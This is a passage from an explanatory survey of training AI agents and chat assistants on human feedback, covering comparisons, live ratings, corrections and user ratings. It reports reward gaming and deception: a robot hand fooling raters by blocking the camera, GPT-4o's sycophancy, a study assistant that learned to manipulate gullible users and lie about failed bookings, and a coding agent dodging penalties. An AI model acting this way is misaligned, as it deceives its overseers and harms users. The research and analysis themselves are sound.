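The researchers used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right, and seven Atari games. Each already had a programmed reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. Contractors made most of the comparisons, averaging three to five seconds per pair, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. For reference, the researchers also trained some agents on the programmed reward itself and others on the choices of a simulated rater that always picked the clip with the higher programmed reward.

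In the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they slightly outperformed those agents. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, for which human comparisons worked better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

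The Atari games were harder, and the human raters made 5,500 comparisons for each.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Simulated choices matched the true reward or came close, with only 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest | Simulated choices came near the true reward, but learning was slower |
| Qbert | The same with simulated choices; with human choices, the agent never got past the first level |
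| Space Invaders, Breakout | Simulated choices brought large improvements but never matched the true reward |
| Enduro | Human choices beat the same learning method trained on the game score |

In the racing game Enduro, an agent that moves at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it learns little from the score. The raters favoured clips in which the car was getting closer to overtaking, so the agent received useful feedback earlier. In most of the other games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer simulated comparisons, or somewhat better. However, each result with human raters comes from a single run, and one of the researchers compared the clips for two of the robotics tasks.

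The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. They trained the hopping robot to do backflips and land upright with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of their time. They used 800 comparisons to train a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to train the Enduro car to stay level with the traffic.

People can only compare behaviour the agent has already tried, so if the agent never finds the start of a good strategy, no clip will show one. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a remedy for games that need a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. The agent first imitates an expert's play, then improves on it with a reward model trained on comparisons and demonstrations.

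### Why the comparisons have to continue

Christiano and colleagues tested their method by removing one part at a time, using simulated choices. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same volley endlessly.

The researchers attribute this to the early clips, which show only a beginner's behaviour. The reward model learns the part of the true reward that matters at that stage, and the agent then reaches situations the clips didn't cover as it practises. Maximizing a partial reward can produce very strange behaviour. Knox and Stone's Mountain Car agents had gone wrong in a similar way when they practised on frozen reward models. If raters keep comparing new clips during training, they can object to the volley once it appears.

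In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were made at the start, on clips of random behaviour. The rest arrived at a falling rate, because the agent changes fastest early on. In Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would have enough influence.

Continued comparisons don't help if the rater can't see what is wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the raters because, unlike a trainer in the room, they couldn't look from another angle.

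### Which advantages the experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could compare clips more consistently than they could score them. Their experiment on the two methods used a simulated rater that made no mistakes, so it could not test human consistency, but it did show that choices can be easier for a network to learn from. They trained one set of reward models on choices between clips and another on each clip's exact total reward. Choices worked much better in the robotics tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely that the network had trouble fitting them. In Atari, where the program reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

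Other studies suggest that both ratings and comparisons are noisy. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. Even so, agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts got 12.8 per cent of comparisons wrong when they judged clips in pairs, and 10.8 per cent with an interface that let them compare whole groups of behaviours. Neither study had the same people both score and compare the same clips, which would be the direct test.

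Clips also remove the reaction delay. TAMER has to estimate which of the last few steps a key press refers to, whereas a rater sees the whole clip before answering. This advantage follows from the design, and the 2017 experiments did not measure how much it helped. They tested clips against single frames in the robotics tasks and found that a comparison of clips was considerably more useful for training the model. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips in that proportional range.

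The argument for labelling clips instead of live behaviour is that training takes too long for a person to watch. Each Atari agent practised for 50 million steps, which would take about 926 hours to watch at the clips' speed of 15 steps a second. Christiano and colleagues argued that live training was infeasible at this scale, and their experiments did not include a live trainer.

The experiments showed that very few judgements were enough. With 5,500 comparisons, the raters answered about once for every 9,000 steps, and the clips they saw covered at most 0.55 per cent of the agent's experience. Deep TAMER's trainers had given a signal about every 25 steps. But much of this reduction comes from using a reward model in place of the person, and a model trained on scores could do that too. At the US minimum wage, the labels for one Atari game cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing.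 The experiments therefore show that comparisons are cheap enough for deep reinforcement learning, but not that scores would have cost more.

### A constant that comparisons cannot reveal

Comparing clips of equal length cannot determine a constant added to the reward at every step, and that constant matters when episodes vary in length. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero. They also removed variable-length episodes, so the constant no longer affected which policy was best. When a simulated robot fell over, the episode continued and the agent had to learn that falling was bad. When an Atari game ended, it restarted without any signal to the agent, so play became one long episode, as in the maze that sent Kermitbot back to the start.

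In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) used human choices to show how much harm the constant can do. They taught Mechanical Turk workers to drive a delivery van on a grid of 100 cells. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, and lost 50 for hitting a sheep and 1 or 2 for most moves. The workers then compared clips that were each three moves long. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

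The researchers scored the resulting policies on a scale where random driving gets 0 and perfect driving gets 1. With all the data, a reward model based on summed reward led to nearly perfect driving. When they left out the pairs containing clips that ended early, the score fell to −12.7, far worse than random. Those pairs had determined the constant because the researchers set the reward after an ending to 0, so the constant was added fewer times in a clip that ended after one move than in one that ended after three.

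Adding such clips is an imperfect fix because it assumes that people see the time after an ending as worth nothing. Someone might, for example, be pleased that the van is free for another delivery.

Comparisons can also fail to show how large a reward is. Suppose a gamble has an equal chance of winning 11 or losing 10, while a safe choice earns 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, it would be worth −0.5. A rater who always picks the clip with the better outcome would rank winning first, safety second and losing last in both cases, so the model cannot learn whether to gamble. It can learn this only if raters are less consistent when two clips are close in value, because how often they prefer one clip then depends on the size of the gap.

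### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

The 2017 formula adds up the rewards inside a clip and doesn't account for where the clip starts and ends. Suppose Kermitbot gets −1 for every move and is ten moves from the water. In one clip it takes two steps towards the water, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time, though most would surely prefer the first.

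Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call its regret:

regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

V* is the highest return the robot can get from a cell onwards. At the start it is −10. Two steps towards the water bring the robot to a cell where V* is −8, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. Two steps away bring it to a cell where V* is −12, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. If the logistic formula uses regret in place of summed reward, the clip with less regret has a 0.98 probability of being preferred.

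When actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is the sum of its actions' advantages with the sign reversed. These advantages are measured against the best policy, so an optimal action always scores 0, whereas COACH measures advantage against the agent's current policy. A choice between clips is therefore closer to a label on the actions than to feedback on the agent's progress.

The delivery data partly support this view. Among pairs whose total rewards differed by the same amount, people tended to choose the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects. Calculated from the average loss, the typical probability assigned to people's actual choices was 0.54 under summed reward and 0.56 under regret, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Regret fits better, but neither formula predicts individual choices well. When the researchers fitted the weights in a third formula, the starting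 position received only about half the weight that regret gives it. With small amounts of data, the regret model also led to nearly perfect driving more often than the summed-reward model.

The instructions may affect how people choose between clips. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to consider only "events you actually witness in the clip", which should push people towards judging by summed reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people to compare clips in a particular way can bring their choices closer to that method. Changing the wording of the question also helped, though the effect was not significant in every case. A designer may therefore be able to choose how raters judge clips instead of only guessing.

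### Treating an advantage as a reward

If people choose by regret and the designer fits the 2017 formula, the model learns advantages, which the agent then adds up as if they were rewards. Knox and colleagues found in 2023 that this would do no harm if the model were exact. The best move in every cell earns 0 and every other move earns less, so the agent maximises its total by taking the best move each time, without planning ahead and whatever the discount factor. In the maze with −1 per move, each step away from the water has an advantage of −2, so walking in circles can only lose reward.

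Real models make errors. If a model scores the best move in some cells slightly above 0, a loop through those cells can earn a positive total, and the agent may never finish. If it scores the best moves below 0, the agent may take the quickest route to any state that ends the episode.

In their simulated grid worlds, the researchers could completely remove both problems by shifting the learned values until the best move in every state scored exactly 0. They advise against doing this in practice, because the shift could change which policy is best if people had actually judged by summed reward. Taking the move with the highest learned advantage is simpler and also avoids the problem, but it too depends on people choosing by regret. Using clips that run past the end of an episode is a compromise, which moved the best values closer to 0 without requiring the designer to assume that people judge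 by regret or by summed reward.

One benefit of using advantages as rewards is that the agent gets immediate feedback on each move. In 100 simulated tasks, Q-learning learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward. Something similar may have helped in Enduro, where raters favoured cars that were about to overtake. Immediate feedback cannot explain why 1,400 simulated comparisons slightly beat the true reward in the robotics tasks, because those comparisons were based only on summed reward.

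The same reasoning applies to language models trained on comparisons of single replies. Designers usually have the model maximize the learned score of its next reply, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards in a long conversation, but makes sense if they are advantages.

### GUIDE: continuous ratings of a live agent

Live scoring continued after 2017. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced the buttons with an on-screen window. The trainer moved the mouse pointer over it to show how well the agent was doing, which gave the program a rating between −1 and 1 at every step. Because the ratings were continuous, the researchers could correct for the trainer's reaction time by shifting them all by a fixed amount. After testing on themselves, they chose two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two faster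 tasks.

The program added each rating to the programmed reward, and the agent maximized the sum with γ at 0.99. At the same time, a neural network learned to predict the ratings. After ten minutes the trainer left, and the network supplied ratings for another ten.

Fifty people with no previous knowledge of the tasks or algorithms took part, far more than in most earlier studies of live training. The tasks were bowling, finding a treasure in a partly visible maze, and catching an opponent in a similar maze. All the methods did about equally well in bowling. In the mazes, GUIDE's agents had a success rate up to 30 per cent higher than that of agents that learned from the programmed reward alone, and they reached the same level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, their success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of agents trained with a version of Deep TAMER that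 the researchers had adapted to these tasks.

GUIDE's agents learned from the programmed reward as well as from people, while the Deep TAMER agents learned only from people, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of continuous ratings.

The programmed reward probably kept the agents from circling for praise, which they might otherwise have done because they were far-sighted and added up live ratings in tasks with a goal. In the mazes, this reward was −1 for every step and +10 for reaching the target. If the program added the ratings without rescaling them, even a step with the highest possible rating earned 0, so no loop could have a positive total. Episodes also lasted at most 15 seconds. The result is good evidence that live ratings can speed up learning when a programmed reward already defines success, but we can infer little from it about tasks where the trainer has to define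 success.

Before training, participants took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes. Those with higher scores tended to train better agents. People with faster reactions got better results in the chasing game, perhaps because a fixed shift of one second fits their ratings better in a fast task. Zhang and colleagues did not try to correct for these differences between trainers.

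### Pref-GUIDE: turning ratings into comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) provides the closest test of scores against comparisons on the same data. It reused the recorded ratings from GUIDE's 50 trainers and the agents saved when the trainers left. It changed only how a reward model learned from the ratings and guided the agent from then on.

GUIDE trains a network to predict each rating. This is difficult if a trainer rates a move 0.6 early on and the same move 0.2 eight minutes later, and the recordings contained many nearly identical scenes with very different ratings. The new method compares only ratings from the same five-second window, in which the trainer's standard has had little time to change. Each window holds ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. Two ratings that differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, or 0.1, count as a tie, so 0.6 beats 0.3 but ties with 0.55. The method then trains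 the reward model on these pairs with the same logistic formula as in 2017.

The agents continued without their trainers for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes. Among the 15 trainers with the highest test scores, comparisons beat GUIDE's predicted ratings in all three tasks. Among all 50 trainers, comparisons did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Comparing ratings within a window corrects for a trainer whose standard drifts, but not for one who isn't paying attention. It also discards information, because if the trainer disliked everything the agent did in five seconds, the model learns only that some of those moments were better than others.

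The researchers therefore added voting. They trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people and had all the models vote on every pair of clips. A vote of 35 to 15 for one clip would give a label of about 0.7. This version did best in every task, with either group of trainers. In both mazes, it beat a detailed reward function written by experts. Labels that recorded the size of the majority worked better than labels that recorded only the winner. Putting everyone's data into one training set worked well in bowling, but in the mazes it did worse than voting.

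With voting, each agent benefited from the judgements of 50 people, while a GUIDE agent learned from one. Part of the improvement may come from using more people, and a fairer test would also average the predictions of 50 GUIDE networks. The comparison without voting is fairer, but its results were mixed.

The choices in the study came from live ratings, with their reaction delays and lapses of attention, rather than from people comparing two clips. The experiment shows that a program can sometimes learn more from scores by treating them as comparisons. It does not show whether the same people would have given better information if the researchers had asked them to compare clips.

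### Saying which way to change

From scores and comparisons, an agent learns how good its behaviour was, but it has to find something better on its own. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) used relative feedback, such as "more to the left", so that a trainer could guide the agent towards a better action without knowing the exact answer. Sophie's trainers had tried to give similar guidance through the reward channel.

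A neural network learns to predict the trainer's correction for any situation and action. The program then applies the predicted corrections repeatedly. If a robot plans to head 60 degrees too far to the right and each correction turns it 20 degrees to the left, three corrections put it on course. During training, the network corrected the agent's actions in every second episode, for a limited number of episodes. The agent still learned only from the programmed reward, so it could not gain reward by going in circles to get more advice.

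In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the training time by about a third. Good-or-bad labels needed five times as many answers for the same gain. For a simulated four-legged robot navigating obstacles, 350 to 500 corrections were enough, while good-or-bad labels needed almost ten times as many. Only 50 to 100 demonstrations were enough in the obstacle task, but demonstrations were no better than corrections in billiards.

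All these comparisons used programs as trainers, so they measure how much information each kind of answer carries when it is correct. They don't show how often people would answer wrongly or how tiring they would find the work. Schiavi and colleagues also gave 500 corrections themselves in less than 40 minutes, choosing between "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "already optimal". The resulting policy steered a real robot through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. They did not repeat this with good-or-bad labels.

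Corrections can also teach a preference that the programmed reward leaves out. After about 500 corrections, the simulated robot passed obstacles on a chosen side 96 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent, and was no less likely to reach its goal.

The method worked less well when the robot needed a different plan. In a building with doorways and narrow corridors, the original policy reached its goal 68 per cent of the time and collided 4 per cent of the time. When the researchers allowed corrections of any size, success fell to 61 per cent and collisions rose to 21 per cent. A route-planning program with the same freedom succeeded 93 per cent of the time. Relative feedback also needs actions that can be adjusted in some direction, such as turning further left. It doesn't work for a choice between separate actions, such as picking up the flour or picking up the eggs.

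## User ratings as reward for chat assistants

Companies first trained chat assistants on the judgements of paid raters, who often picked the better of two replies. Once the assistants had millions of users, companies could also collect ratings from them through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. The buttons work much like Kermitbot's two keys, but the people pressing them are customers who came for help with their own tasks.

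### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chat assistant ChatGPT. By 27 April it was clear that the new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). AI researchers call this tendency to please "sycophancy". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

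In this kind of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the high-scoring replies become more likely. Which replies score highest depends on the weight given to each signal. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight 1 and approval has weight w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5w and 0.6 + 0.9w, so training favours the flattering reply once w is above 0.5.

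The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The update also included more recent data and changes to memory, which carries information about a user from one chat to the next. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. Neither statement compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, so they do not show how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

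None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the other results were good, including those of an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers. In such tests it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It had also just used thumbs ratings to train the model, so a flattering reply that earned a thumbs-up counted as a success in both training and testing.

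OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned to offer users an optional early trial and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It kept using thumbs data, which it still considered useful, but said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Other evidence supports the idea that users reward flattery. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, similarly found that conversations flagged as potentially distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher rate of thumbs-up than the baseline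 for Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The ratings were voluntary, and the study did not test what a model would learn from them.

### Simulated users who could be manipulated

A few months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model could learn from such ratings. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In most settings, another copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

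The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. The good and bad examples don't have to be paired. They repeated the cycle with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

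Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- In therapy-style chats, the assistant encouraged people who wanted to drink, steal or use violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something risky, it left out the dangers.
- In political conversations, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

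At first, every simulated user rewarded replies that encouraged harmful habits, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made only some users manipulable and gave the assistant a short profile of each user, which described the manipulable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2 per cent of the total, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. Encouraging everyone would have earned less reward, because the other 98 per cent rated such replies badly. The assistant still targeted manipulable users when the profiles did not mention gullibility.

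Cobot's designers had built in separate treatment for each user, but this assistant learned it from ratings and profiles alone.

Williams and colleagues tried two main countermeasures. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This improved the model's scores on published safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

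Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When only 2 per cent of users were manipulable, the trained model scored the same as the original on these tests. The behaviour also appeared in a different family of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers chose settings in which bad behaviour would be rewarded. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who tried the risky activity had a good experience. The experiment therefore shows that ratings can teach a model to manipulate people if some users reward manipulation, but it doesn't show how often real users would.

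### What live signals have improved

Live signals have brought measurable gains, especially where they show whether a piece of work was useful. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, trained a model that suggests a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor. In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the user would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion is worth

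0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 0.25. The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that edits code, on users' responses, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports an A/B test in which Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

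Composer also learned to avoid punishment. The training program originally discarded attempts with an invalid command, so the agent could escape a negative reward on hard tasks by issuing an invalid command. It also started asking questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers began counting invalid commands as failures and changed the reward for edits.

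### Training on hearts

A heart under a reply tells the developer less than an accepted edit does. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chat assistant on "Love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A reward model learned to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and its prediction joined existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. The researchers then gave three versions of the assistant to different users:

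| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model, so they do not show directly that users found the assistant less helpful.

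The assistant learned to say goodbye because users often gave a heart to close a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to get one. With the highest weight on hearts, the assistant sometimes said goodbye for no reason, turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A heart at the end of a chat may reflect an earlier question that made the answer possible, but the reward model credits only the reply that received it, whereas TAMER divided a late signal among several recent actions.

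The designers also trained the reward model to treat every reply without a heart as a negative example. This put the assistant's valid refusals at a disadvantage, because users seldom reward a refusal. I-SABL, by contrast, could learn what a particular trainer's silence meant.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, found similar biases in thumbs-up data from Meta's character chatbots and decided against using it directly as reward. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. They also predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat, but used these predictions only to help choose examples for an earlier stage of training. Seven of the eight versions they released after launch increased engagement in week-long trials. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in how widely people used the chatbots and 19.4 per cent in how much active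 users used them.

The eighth version is an example of a model fitting its reward too closely. Its replies scored higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time on the reward model trained on user traffic. This win rate was well above the usual range, yet use per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues then capped the win rate at 65 per cent.

They also found that old judgements became less useful as the chatbot changed. A reward model's scores were often little better than chance on interactive chats collected after its training data. In a separate live trial, training on conversations with the latest chatbot led to 10.6 per cent more use per active user than training on conversations with older versions. This supports the finding from Atari that people need to keep judging new behaviour during training.

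### One reply or a whole conversation

Han and colleagues scored one reply at a time, and Nie and colleagues kept the earlier conversation fixed and trained only the final reply. This resembles myopic learning, so positive circuits like Kermitbot's should do little harm. The goodbyes fit this account, since a model trained to maximize hearts over a whole conversation would have had reason to keep people talking. But Han and colleagues did not train a far-sighted version for comparison, so their trial does not isolate the effect of looking ahead.

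A model that maximized the sum of ratings over a conversation could score higher by delaying a complete answer. Suppose a complete answer gets a rating of 1 and ends the chat, while each partial answer gets 0.3. Without discounting, four partial answers total 1.2, more than the complete answer. So far, the comparison with Kermitbot is only an analogy. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. Their paper also describes a conversation's score as a sum in one place and an average in another, and an average would not rise just because a conversation was longer.

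Even a myopic model can learn to prolong conversations if the training signal is whether the user continues. Nie and colleagues used this signal to help choose training examples, with the aim of increasing engagement. Their trials show that people used the chatbots more, but do not show whether people were glad that they did.

### Who gives the ratings

Cobot's users are the closest earlier parallel to people who rate a chat assistant, since both gave feedback mostly for their own amusement. Cobot's users gave feedback far more often than Meta's users gave hearts, and the most devoted of them mainly changed how Cobot behaved towards themselves. Hearts for Meta's assistant clustered in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversations, and training on them changed the assistant for everyone in the trial group.

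People who rate replies may want different things from those who don't. A company can't establish this from heart ratings alone. It would have to ask a random sample of the users who don't rate.

The virtual dog's trainers are a weaker parallel to chat users. Their feedback worked best when treated as a message, but they knew they were teaching. A user who taps a heart after the assistant says "good night" may only be being polite.

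### Learning from what users write next

Users often explain in their next message what was wrong with a reply. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined more than a million recorded ChatGPT conversations. They found that 26.5 per cent of user messages refined a request or gave feedback on the reply, while only 1.25 per cent expressed praise. Sophie's trainers, by contrast, gave mostly positive rewards. Chat users may have less reason to encourage the learner because they want a usable answer, though many of their follow-ups add detail rather than criticism.

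Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its reply using the user's follow-up, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. The model became better at following instructions and suiting individual users. A similar method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, but the users who pointed out mistakes were simulated. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of real follow-ups helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

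*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from a follow-up without turning it into a rating. The program compares the probability of each word in the original reply before and after the model reads the user's response. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", the assistant adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the first extra word from 0.4 to 0.1, the training signal for that word is

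ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39

so the model becomes less likely to write it. The paper calls this signal an advantage. Like the feedback COACH assumes, it depends on what the model currently does. If the model already gives the extra word a probability of 0.1 before reading the complaint, and the complaint doesn't change that, the signal is zero.
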